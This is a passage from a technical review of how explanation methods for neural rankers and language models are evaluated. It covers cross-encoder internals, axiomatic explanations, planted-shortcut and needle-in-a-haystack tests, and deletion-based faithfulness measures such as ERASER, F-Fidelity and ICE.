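This account partly contradicts Zhan and colleagues, who say in the notes to their code that query tokens collect information from the passage, but that the vectors of passage tokens don't depend on the query. Vast and colleagues found transfers in both directions equally important.

An earlier experiment shows why such questions are hard to settle. In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025) blocked one kind of transfer at a time in MonoBERT. A random order would have given an NDCG of 0.48.

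| Transfers blocked | NDCG |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| From passage to query | 0.80 |
| From query to passage | 0.79 |
| Within the passage | 0.67 |
| Everything into the query | 0.66 |
| Everything into the passage | 0.62 |
| Everything into a separator | 0.81 |
| Everything into the output token | 0.48 |

Blocking transfers between the query and the passage in only one direction hardly mattered, probably because information could still flow in the other direction. The same problem arises with "rail strike rail", where deleting either "rail" changes nothing. In the 2026 study, blocking all transfers within and between the query and the passage reduced all three models to random rankings on the TREC queries. The separator result is clearer and supports the idea that attention to separators does nothing.

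*Pathway to Relevance* (2025) gives a more specific description of MiniLM. It used path patching, which changes the signal passing between two parts of a network and measures the effect on the output. It found that the model computes something like BM25 with matches of meaning added. Some attention heads compute a soft count of how often a query word or a related word occurs. Like BM25's second factor, this count levels off with repetition and takes account of the passage's length. The model's embeddings contain information about how rare each word is, as in BM25's first factor. A linear combination of these signals correlated at 0.80 with the model's scores, so the description is good but leaves roughly a third of the variation in scores unexplained.

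Eight of the ten MiniLM heads that Neuron Integrated Gradients ranked as most important were also among the matching heads in *Pathway to Relevance*. This agreement is fairly strong evidence that these heads matter, because one method relies on gradients and the other on interventions.

### Signals that a passage is not relevant

MiniLM may base its scores on signs that a passage is irrelevant. Vast and colleagues first noticed this when they let the output token receive information only from itself, and MiniLM still kept about 80% of its ranking performance. A leak in their method partly explains this result. They set the other attention weights to zero after the model had computed them, so the size of the remaining weight still depended on the rest of the text.

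They then took a query and an unrelated passage, blocked everything except the output token's attention to itself, and raised that weight from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.14 for MonoBERT-large and 0.73 for MonoBERT-base, whose probability did not rise steadily. MiniLM seems to treat a passage as relevant unless information from the other tokens counts against it. A version of MiniLM trained on harder examples predicted "relevant" at every weight.

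This experiment used a single query and passage and put the models in a state they would never reach in normal use. The attention patterns are better evidence. Several heads in MiniLM put more weight on connections between query and passage when the passage was irrelevant, and the same heads did so on the TREC queries and in the other domains. Vast and colleagues say they don't fully understand these heads, so the finding is tentative.

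If this is right, a highlight that shows only positive words could miss most of the explanation. For example, a ranker might start every text at 4 points and subtract 3 for each word it classifies as off-topic. "Rail strike" scores 4, and "rail timetable" scores 1 because "timetable" is off-topic. Deleting "rail" or "strike" changes neither score, so "timetable" is the only word with a nonzero attribution, −3. A positive-only highlight would mark nothing in either text, although the penalty for "timetable" fully explains their order.

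Showing negative words would fix this example, but readers can't always tell from a word's sign which step produced it. Suppose instead that a ranker subtracts points when a query word is missing from the passage. Deleting "strike" would lower the score, so "strike" would be green, as it would be if the ranker added points for finding the word. The highlight would be right about the effect of "strike" in both cases, but it wouldn't show which method the ranker used.

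### Explaining an order by retrieval rules

A description of what a ranker does can also use rules that people already understand. Search researchers have proposed many such rules, which they call axioms (unrelated to Shapley's). Under one axiom, if two documents have the same length, the one with more occurrences of the query word should rank higher. Under another, documents should rank higher if the query words are close together.

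*Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (Völske, Bondarenko et al., 2021) tries to reconstruct rankings from 20 rules. For each pair of documents, each rule favors one document, favors the other or gives no preference. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, is then trained to predict the ranker's order from these preferences. The trees show which rules were most useful for the prediction. Fidelity here is the share of new pairs that the forest puts in the same order as the ranker, so guessing would give 0.5.

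With a separate forest for each query, fidelity was 0.67 to 0.72 for three neural rankers on the news collection Robust04, but only 0.59 and 0.61 for two BERT rankers on MS MARCO. Even for BM25, whose formula is fully known, it was only 0.75 on Robust04 and 0.64 on MS MARCO. The rules therefore miss a lot of what even simple rankers do, partly because many of them rarely apply. Völske and colleagues relaxed the requirement of equal length to allow a difference of 10%, but even with this change only about 7% of the pairs on Robust04 met it.

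The method also explained large differences in score fairly well but small ones poorly. This makes it less useful to searchers, because they most need explanations for the top results, which often have similar scores. For the query "piracy", the forest put 82% of the pairs from DRMM's ranking in the right order, but the rules agreed poorly with the order of the top ten.

A good fit also doesn't show that the ranker uses the rules. PL2, a classical formula that counts only exact matches, had one of the best-explained rankings on Robust04. Yet for large differences in score, two of the three most useful rules for explaining PL2 rewarded words similar in meaning to the query, which PL2 can't detect. Völske and colleagues acknowledge that the rules' success can be "somewhat incidental" to the ranker's own criteria. Any explanation that treats the ranker as a black box has this weakness, which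 is a good reason to examine the model's internal steps.

### What internal explanations leave to highlights

These studies would be of little help to a searcher who wants to know why one page came first. Vast and colleagues averaged over many queries to find the units that matter for ranking in general. A searcher who knows that MiniLM matches exact words before meanings still doesn't know which words it matched in this page. One could trace the model's steps for a single text, but the result would be a large set of transfers between tokens, which someone would still have to simplify for the searcher.

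The work also takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each model. Vast and colleagues decided against path patching because running it on three models and ten datasets would have taken too long to compute. Their three models performed about equally well but differed in their final steps, so a description of one cross-encoder may not fit another. The study covers only models based on BERT, and the larger language models that now rank passages may work differently.

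Studies of a model's internal steps often rely on attribution, so they share its problems. Neuron Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and Vast and colleagues used padding tokens. In the two MonoBERT models, the method assigned high importance to some transfers into the separators. Further checks suggested that these transfers carried no useful information and only drew attention away from other tokens. Vast and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't always identify the units that matter. They describe explanations based on input words as complementary to their own work.

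These objections are weaker when the reader is a developer, who usually wants to understand a model across many queries. Vast and colleagues report that they used their findings to remove unnecessary transfers from a cross-encoder, which made it much faster and improved its results in unfamiliar domains. They could not have identified those transfers from highlights.

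## Do highlights find the words that are known to matter?

Nobody can tell which words produced a neural ranker's score by reading its millions of parameters, so highlights can't be checked against the true attributions. Comparing highlights with the words people think should matter only tests plausibility. Researchers have therefore constructed cases in which they know beforehand which words matter. They use rankers simple enough to read, plant a cause in the training data, or surround the relevant words with text that should make no difference.

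In such cases, researchers usually know which words matter but not exactly how much. Even for the toy ranker, whose rules are all written down, "strike" in text A scores 3 by single-word removal and 2.5 by the Shapley value. But both methods show that "strike" matters in text A, and both give "timetable" zero in text B. Researchers can therefore use a test with a known answer to catch a highlight that misses a decisive word or colours an irrelevant one, but not to decide between 2.5 and 3.

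### Rankers that people can read

A decision tree scores a document by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features. The tree in *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* used at most four tests per document. Its features were numbers from the MQ2008 dataset, such as the BM25 score of a page's title. Each test result moves the predicted score up or down, and that change is the tested feature's true attribution. For one document, a test of the URL feature moved the prediction from 0.375 to 0.606, so that feature's attribution was 0.231. Features that were not tested got zero.

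The paper uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare these attributions with those of LIRME and EXS, which adapt LIME to rankers. The correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. EXS averaged 0.30 on the tree, and LIRME did slightly worse. On LambdaMART, a ranker that adds up the outputs of several trees, both averaged about 0.12.

The result for the tree is less bad than it looks. MQ2008 has almost 50 features, so a path that tests four of them leaves about 45 tied at zero. A method that ranked the four used features perfectly but gave every other feature its own tiny nonzero value would still have a correlation just under 0.5. Both methods were also fairly good at finding the single most important feature. The LambdaMART result is hard to interpret because the ranker was very poor, with an NDCG of 0.066. A faithful explanation should still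 identify what causes a poor ranker's scores, but the explanations might do better on a good ranker.

An additive ranker should be an easier test for LIME, because its features contribute independently. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues trained one with a small neural network for each of 100 numerical features, and took each network's output as the feature's true attribution. They explained the documents ranked second and tenth for 20 queries, and measured how much each explanation method's list of important features overlapped with the true list.

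Random attributions scored 1.93 for the documents ranked second, with 5,000 altered copies of each. LIRME scored 1.98, KernelSHAP 1.96, and the three versions of EXS between 1.90 and 1.99. The researchers' own variants of LIME, which alter the feature values in other ways, scored up to 2.46. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the list, nearly every method did about as well as chance.

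However, the true attributions in this test are partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to every output of one small network and subtracting 5 from every output of another would leave all the ranker's scores unchanged but change the "true" attributions of both features. The Shapley value measures each network's output relative to its average over other documents, so even a perfectly computed Shapley value could disagree with the raw outputs. LIME measures roughly how steeply the score changes around the document's own values. The methods may therefore have failed partly because they measure something other than the raw outputs.

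The third view has this difficulty too. An additive ranker's score is an exact sum of its parts, but someone still has to choose a zero point for each part before comparing them.

Neither study used words as features, so their results tell us more about fitting surrogates to numerical data than about token highlights. LIME did much better in Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier test on interpretable text classifiers.

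### Planted shortcuts

Instead of simplifying the model, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained ordinary text classifiers on data with a planted cause. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labelled each copy according to the tokens. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** One token means label 0 and another means label 1.
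- **Token in context.** The same tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The copies made each training set 20% larger. To check that the models had learned the shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues tested them on new texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. The models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, which is chance level. The planted tokens therefore almost certainly decided the output.

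A good highlight should rank these tokens highest. Precision is the share of the top one or two tokens (depending on the shortcut) that were planted. The table shows precision averaged over three datasets and three shortcuts for BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The first method uses the size of the gradient and ignores its sign.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
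| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, best baseline | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, so a developer can't assume that a method that works on one ranker will work on another. A method that works on one shortcut can also fail on a slightly harder one. On the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the embedding found the single-token shortcut every time in all three datasets, but its precision was only 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut in long film reviews.

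LIME was the most consistent of the four methods. This is good evidence for the first view, at least when the user can run the model on thousands of altered copies of the text. With only 100 copies, LIME's precision on BERT for ordered pairs in long reviews fell from 0.71 to 0.44. The size of the gradient did better on BERT and needs only one backward pass, but it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the score.

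Integrated Gradients satisfies its axioms with any baseline, but its average precision on BERT was 0.65 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.44 with all-zero embeddings and 0.36 with the padding token. Randl and colleagues found that the baselines ranked in a similar order on dense retrievers. Satisfying the axioms therefore doesn't prevent poor results from a poor baseline, but testing baselines on a planted shortcut can help the user pick a better one.

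These figures come from a single training run of each model, and the models are classifiers, not rankers. The planted tokens are also unlike any natural word, so a method might rank them highly because they are conspicuous rather than because the model relies on them. Bastings and colleagues reduced this risk for the two-token shortcuts by adding one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the labels. A fuller check would be to compute highlights for the same text with a second model that doesn't use the tokens, and see whether the tokens are still highlighted.

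### Does the highlight depend on what the model learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced an influential check of this kind for images. They computed a highlight for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and computed the highlight again. If the highlight stays the same, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. In a second check, they compared highlights from a normal network with highlights from one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

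Plain gradients changed a lot under both checks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were random. For Integrated Gradients, the unsigned picture still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had become random, and someone looking only at that picture could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation. The signed attributions, however, lost their correlation with the originals almost at once.

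The outline problem doesn't seem to carry over to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the check on a BERT classifier in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. The highlights from Integrated Gradients became unrelated to the originals, with a median similarity near zero. Their explanation is that the method multiplies by the input, which in an image copies the picture's outline into the highlight whatever the weights are. A token's embedding has no such visible pattern, and positive and negative values largely cancel when the method adds them up.

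Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that passing the check is weak evidence that a highlight is right. Random noise passes with an excellent score because two sets of noise have nothing in common. But a faithful highlight should partly survive when only the later layers are random. For example, if a ranker's early layers discard the word "timetable", the word can't affect the ranking score whatever the later layers do, so its attribution should stay at zero. The check is useful for rejecting methods that ignore the model, but not for choosing among the rest.

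*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) combined a planted cause with the comparison that Bastings and colleagues' test lacked. The researchers trained image networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help to tell them apart. A third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs in the test images.

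The highlights barely reflected whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training. With all five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, the watermarked area got roughly twice the average importance, even in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while its usefulness in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no network, also highlighted the watermark.

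So a developer who sees a watermark highlighted can't conclude that the network relies on it. But Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions, where Adebayo and colleagues had found the clearest changes. A network may also have to process a useless watermark to recognize the animal behind it, so some attribution to the watermark could be correct. And brightness drove much of the effect, but words have no direct equivalent of it. For token highlights, the study is mainly a reason to distrust successes measured without a comparison model. Failures such as the low precision of gradient times embedding on BERT still count against a method, because a conspicuous token should have been easy to find.

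### A needle in a haystack

Long prompts allow a third kind of test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in an unrelated essay. They asked a language model for the password, checked that it answered correctly, and computed attributions for the answer. They counted the instructions at the start, the hidden sentence and the final question as relevant, and everything else as distractor text. The hit ratio is

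hit ratio = attribution on the relevant tokens / attribution on all tokens

They tested seven existing methods, mainly on Llama-2-7B. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the attribution fell on the distractor text. Hit ratios dropped as prompts grew longer, and beyond 2,000 tokens several methods came close to a baseline that gives every token the same attribution. In an example from AT2, a method that learns how to combine a model's attention weights, much of the misplaced attribution fell on punctuation and common words such as "the".

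The falling hit ratios are less alarming than they look, because the small attributions of distractor tokens add up as prompts get longer. About 75 tokens in each prompt were relevant. Suppose a highlight gives each of them an attribution of 10 and each distractor token an attribution of 1. The hit ratio is then 45% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 16% in a prompt of 4,000, although the relevant words stand out equally well in both.

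Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect. The last two columns below show how many times more attribution an average relevant token got than an average distractor token on Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Relevant vs distractor, 1,000 | Relevant vs distractor, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attributions | 7.5% | 1.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
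| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 41.8% | 18.8% | 8.8 | 12.1 |

Gradient times input falls to chance at distinguishing relevant from irrelevant text in long prompts, but AT2 and TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, do about as well in long prompts as in short ones. Even when the average score is good, a few distractor words can be darkly highlighted, and these might mislead a reader. It would be better to report how many of the relevant tokens are among the highest-scoring ones.

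The test also assumes that the distractor text has no effect on the model. The distractors don't change the right answer, but the model may still be a little less confident of "Yin" after 4,000 tokens of essay than after 500. If so, a faithful highlight should give the essay some negative attribution. Supporters of the first view could settle this by deleting the distractors and measuring how the probability of "Yin" changes. The test could also reward an unfaithful highlight, since one that marked only the opening words "You are a helpful" would get a perfect hit ratio.

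### Attention bias optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' own method, attention bias optimisation, is the last row of the table. It starts from the scores sᵢⱼ that a model turns into attention weights, and adds an adjustable number αⱼ, the bias, to every score for token j, in all layers and heads. If the scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the second token's weight is 0.24, and a bias of 1 raises it to 0.47. The method then searches for the biases that minimise

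−log p(answer) + λ × Σ σ(αⱼ)

where σ squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1 and λ is a constant. The first term rewards biases that make the answer more likely. The second penalises large biases, so only tokens that help the answer should keep them. The final biases are the attributions.

Zhang and colleagues had the idea after putting three contradictory passwords in one prompt. The model gave the first password the highest probability, but biasing attention towards the second raised the second's probability from about 14% to about 40%. This shows that attention to a sentence can change the answer, which gives the fourth view some support. AT2 and AtMan, which both work through attention, also support it, because they mostly had the highest hit ratios among the existing methods. Raw attention weights are a poor highlight, but attention becomes more informative when a method measures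 how changing it affects the output.

A token's bias measures how much the answer would gain from extra attention to that token, which may differ from how much the model relied on it. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 50 maths problems that a model had got wrong after misreading or overlooking a word, such as "remaining". Adding a bias to the overlooked words by hand corrected 45 of the answers, so a large bias can belong to a word that had little influence on the original output. The penalty on biases also lowers the distractors' attributions, which directly raises the hit ratio.

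A test on real questions is more convincing because it doesn't use the hit ratio. Zhang and colleagues kept only the 5% of the prompt with the highest attributions and had Qwen3-14B answer from that. Its answers were correct 51% of the time with attention bias optimisation, 36% with AT2, and 0% with equal attributions.

### Newer language models

Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and can process only about 4,000 tokens, so the longest prompts were at its limit. Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models with prompts of up to 10,000 tokens and found that attribution did not collapse as prompts got longer. On Mistral-7B, AT2's hit ratio fell to 5.6% at 10,000 tokens, but an average relevant token still got about eight times as much attribution as a distractor. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient times input was near chance at 3,000 tokens (3.0% against 2.7%) but further above it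 at 10,000 (1.5% against 0.8%).

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on four models, including Qwen2.5 and Phi-3. They placed an unrelated story before a science passage that contained the answer to a question, and subtracted the story's attribution from the passage's. Integrated Gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41, which would mean that the story got more attribution than the passage. But all attributions add up to 1, so no score can exceed 1, yet their own method scores between 4.25 and 5.10. Either the calculation or its description is wrong, and the figures are of little use until someone corrects it.

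*DeltaTrace* (2026) measures the share of relevant tokens that a method recovers within a fixed budget, such as 10% of the prompt, which is a better measure than the hit ratio. On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the paper's new method found more of the relevant text than an existing one when the prompt asked for two, four or eight hidden items. The comparison on Qwen3.5-9B covers only these two methods, so it doesn't retest the seven.

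Conversations with AI agents make it harder to say which text is relevant. An agent may look up a flight, mention it in one reply and rely on that reply later. *Tokengeist* (2026) includes tests on conversations like this, where the original source of each piece of information is known. On one benchmark, AT2 and averaged attention found 18% of the sources, because they tended to stop at the agent's latest reply. Applying the same methods again to each reply along the way raised the figure to 87%. The first highlight wasn't necessarily unfaithful, since the model may well have taken the information from its own reply, but it showed only the last step. Supporters of the fourth view would want to see the whole chain.

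## Can deleting words measure faithfulness?

Researchers can plant a cause only in a model they train themselves. To check a highlight on an ordinary model and text, they usually delete the highlighted words and measure how far the score falls. Most claims that a highlight is faithful rely on this kind of test, such as the masking test Randl and colleagues ran on dense retrievers.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

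The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers. Let x be the text, r the highlighted words, and m the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the important words should hurt the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to preserve it. When a highlight scores every word, the tester also has to choose a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

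A ranker's score can take the place of the probability. For text A, which scores 4, the measures are:

| Highlighted words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score of them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rail | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| strike | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ends | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| rail, strike | 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Deleting either "rail" or "strike" lowers the score by 3 points, so the two words do equally well on comprehensiveness. "Strike" does better on sufficiency because it retains 2 points on its own, while "rail" retains only 1. For a one-word highlight, comprehensiveness equals the attribution given by single-word removal. Supporters of the first view can hardly fail a test that measures their own definition, so supporters of the second view have little reason to treat it as neutral.

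Neither measure improves when a highlight shows that "ends" lowers the text's score. Adding "ends" to "rail" and "strike" leaves comprehensiveness at 4 and makes sufficiency worse. To check a negative attribution, one has to delete the word on its own and see whether the score rises.

The two measures can disagree on real data too. On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, attention highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.105, against 0.081 for random highlights. Their sufficiency was 0.583, against 0.487, so they did better than random on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, where lower scores are better. LIME beat random highlights on both. It also had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, but LIME works by deleting words, so the test suits it.

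### Deleting words from a ranked list

A searcher cares about the order of the results, and a large fall in one score may leave that order unchanged. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Valid Explanations for Learning to Rank Models*, therefore compare orders, using Kendall's tau:

validity = τ(order using only the highlighted features, original order)

completeness = −τ(order using only the other features, original order)

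Validity corresponds to sufficiency and completeness to comprehensiveness, but here a higher number is better for both.

In the list with text A above text B ("rail timetable"), keeping only "strike" gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 0. The order is unchanged, so the validity of "strike" is 1. Deleting "strike" leaves both texts with a score of 1. Tau is 0 for a tie, so the completeness of "strike" is 0. Keeping only "rail" makes the texts tie, so its validity is 0. Deleting "rail" leaves A ahead by 1 to 0, so its completeness is −1. "Strike" scores higher on both measures, even though deleting either word lowers text A's score by the same 3 points.

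A highlight can be valid without being complete. If two features carry the same information, either one alone can reproduce the order, but the order breaks down only when both are removed. Completeness reaches its maximum of 1 only when the remaining features exactly reverse the list. A highlight that covers every feature leaves only ties and so scores 0, although Singh and colleagues write that the full set of features has maximum completeness.

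They searched for small, valid sets of features by adding one feature at a time, and report results 10% to 100% better than SHAP's on two standard datasets. Their search optimises a close stand-in for validity, so its lead over SHAP on validity is expected. Their features were numbers, such as a document's BM25 score, so the experiment did not delete any words. Chowdhury and colleagues' fidelity test does concern words, but it reconstructs the ranking from the attributions and never runs the ranker on altered texts.

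### Damage from the deletion itself

The main objection to deletion tests is that a text with words cut out is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts the model was trained on. The score may fall because the text is broken, even if the model did not rely on the deleted words. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found that an ordinary deletion test sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

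With rankers, the damage from deleting words can also raise the score, as when removing an unmatched word raises a BM25 score. The problem is worse for a ranker that works by penalties. Suppose again that every text starts at 4 points and loses 3 for each off-topic word, so "rail timetable" scores 1. "Rail" alone scores 4, which gives it an excellent sufficiency of −3, even though only "timetable" affected the original score. An empty text would get the same sufficiency. Vast and colleagues suspect that MiniLM works partly like this. If they are right, keeping only the highlighted words would be a poor test of its highlights.

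### Retraining and fine-tuning

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The tester computes highlights, removes the highlighted parts from the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on inputs with parts removed, a large fall in accuracy suggests that those parts carried information it needed.

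However, the highlights explain the original model, not the retrained one. Suppose relevant articles tend to contain both "strike" and "walkout", but a ranker relies on "strike" and ignores "walkout". Highlighting "strike" is correct. A ranker retrained without "strike" could learn to use "walkout" and do just as well, so the correct highlight would fail the test. ROAR measures how much the deleted words add to what a model can learn from the rest, which may differ from how much the original model used those words.

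Zheng and colleagues describe two more problems. First, the pattern of gaps can reveal whether a text is relevant. For example, if a method marks early words in relevant texts and late words in irrelevant ones, the new model can learn to predict relevance from the position of the gaps. Second, the tester has to train a separate model for every highlighting method.

Their own fix, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the model once on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of the input. Random gaps leak no information, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explanation method. The test then removes a random selection of the highlighted words, never exceeding the share used in fine-tuning. For a 100-word text with 20 highlighted words and a 10% limit, it removes at most 10 of the highlighted words. When it removes unhighlighted words instead, it removes at most 10 of the 80.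 This keeps the texts close to those used in fine-tuning, but at least 70 unhighlighted words always remain, so the test no longer measures whether the highlighted words are enough by themselves.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues made existing explanation methods worse in steps by adding random changes, so they knew the right order of quality in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered that order better than earlier tests did. This is good evidence that it can distinguish better highlights from worse ones.

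F-Fidelity still tests a fine-tuned model instead of the original. Training on masked text rewards a model for relying on several words instead of one, so the fine-tuned ranker's score might drop less than the original's when "strike" is deleted. The test avoids this problem only if the model people use was trained on masked text from the start, as Steerling was.

### ICE and the comparison with random words

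Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, leave the model unchanged and ask whether a highlight does better than random words under the same treatment. Their test keeps the highlighted words, alters the rest, and computes how much of the prediction survives:

retention = [s(altered text) − s(empty text)] / [s(full text) − s(empty text)]

Here, s is the model's score for its prediction. The test then repeats this with 50 random token sets of the same size as the highlight. The highlight's win rate is the share of those sets it beats. Because the test always keeps the highlighted words, it measures sufficiency, not comprehensiveness.

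ICE alters the other words with one of two removal operators. Deletion drops them, while infilling replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out many of the tokens that would give away the label.

Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model's score for "positive" is 0.78 for the full phrase and 0.50 for an empty text, and the highlight marks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If this beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. Infilling produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, so retention is 0.39, and the win rate is 68%. They call the first result faithful and the second weakly faithful, although their own scale counts any win rate above 60% as faithful.

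The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, and four English tasks: the sentiment of single sentences (SST-2), the sentiment of long film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News) and e-SNLI. For each model and task, Basu and Chakraborty computed attention and gradient highlights for 500 texts and kept the top 20% of tokens. Seven models, four tasks and two kinds of highlight give 56 settings for each operator.

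In the deletion test, the highlights did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 settings, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In one example, the gradient method highlighted "a" but not "gorgeous", "witty" or "seductive".

The figure of 18 probably overstates the problem. Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the margins of error given for other settings run from about 2 to 6 points, so some of the nine may be no different from chance. The clearest failure was GPT-2 on e-SNLI, where gradient highlights won only 29.5% of the time. Ties also count as losses. In text A, "strike" is the best single word to keep, but a random draw also picks it a third of the time and ties, so highlighting "strike" has an expected win rate of only 67%. This hardly matters except in very short texts. A highlight can also lose because it marks words that count against the prediction, such as "ends",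 even though those words do affect the model's output.

The choice of operator sometimes reversed the result. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention highlights won 86.4% of the time under deletion but 42.6% under infilling, while the rate for gradient highlights barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Deletion alone would therefore slightly favor attention, and infilling alone would strongly favor gradients.

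Most differences were much smaller. Across the 28 settings with attention highlights, the median change was about 3 points, and five results crossed the 55% line that Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence. On IMDB, infilling gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it so much. Changing the wording of the prompt also moved the win rate of attention highlights for GPT-2 on SST-2 from 72.7% to 43.4%.

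Infilling doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem, because "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". Comparing with random words solves it only partly, because this cancels damage that is the same for every set of words but not damage that depends on which words remain. In a smaller test on GPT-2, switching from deletion to masking cut the win rate of attention highlights from 59.8% to 12.9%, even though the random sets were masked too.

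Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT, counting the texts on which a highlight was significantly better than random words. On IMDB, the count was zero for both LIME and Integrated Gradients. This result is partly a product of the statistics. With 100 random sets per text, no p-value can be below about 0.01. After the correction for testing 500 texts at once, either no texts or at least 50 can count as significant, so a method that succeeded on 5% of them would still get a zero.

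ICE criticises ERASER for not showing whether highlights beat random words. The criticism is only partly fair, because DeYoung and colleagues did publish ERASER scores for random highlights, averaged over ten runs. ICE adds a comparison for each individual text and a second operator. Its advice to report at least two operators and treat disagreement between them as real uncertainty seems right.

### Do highlights that people agree with score better?

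The e-SNLI data include words that people marked as the reasons for each answer. For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much each highlight overlapped with these words. The overlap was almost uncorrelated with win rate, with a correlation below 0.04 in absolute value for both kinds of highlight on all three models.

This result fits the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness but doesn't prove the two are unrelated. Each correlation used between 351 and 493 texts. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that about 400 texts give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so they could easily have missed a weaker one. Even a correlation of 0.14 would explain only 2% of the variation in win rates, so the result still counts against using human agreement as a substitute for this test.

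The result also covers only one dataset, two simple highlighting methods and the sufficiency side of faithfulness. Win rates for single short texts are noisy, which would hide part of any real relationship. The comparison is between texts, so it doesn't show whether methods that people find more convincing are also more faithful on average.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests avoid a fixed cutoff by using the attributions as probabilities. If a word's attribution is 0.8, the test keeps the word in 80% of the altered copies and blanks it out in the rest. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favours methods with large attributions. A method that gave every word an attribution of 0.9 would keep 90% of the text in the sufficiency test and remove 90% of it in the comprehensiveness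 test. It would probably do well on both, even though it doesn't distinguish between words.

Their correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/n) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. The first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second 1.94. With π at 0.647, α is 2 for the first method and 1 for the second, so the two sets of attributions become identical. The difference in their original test scores would have come entirely from how much text they kept.

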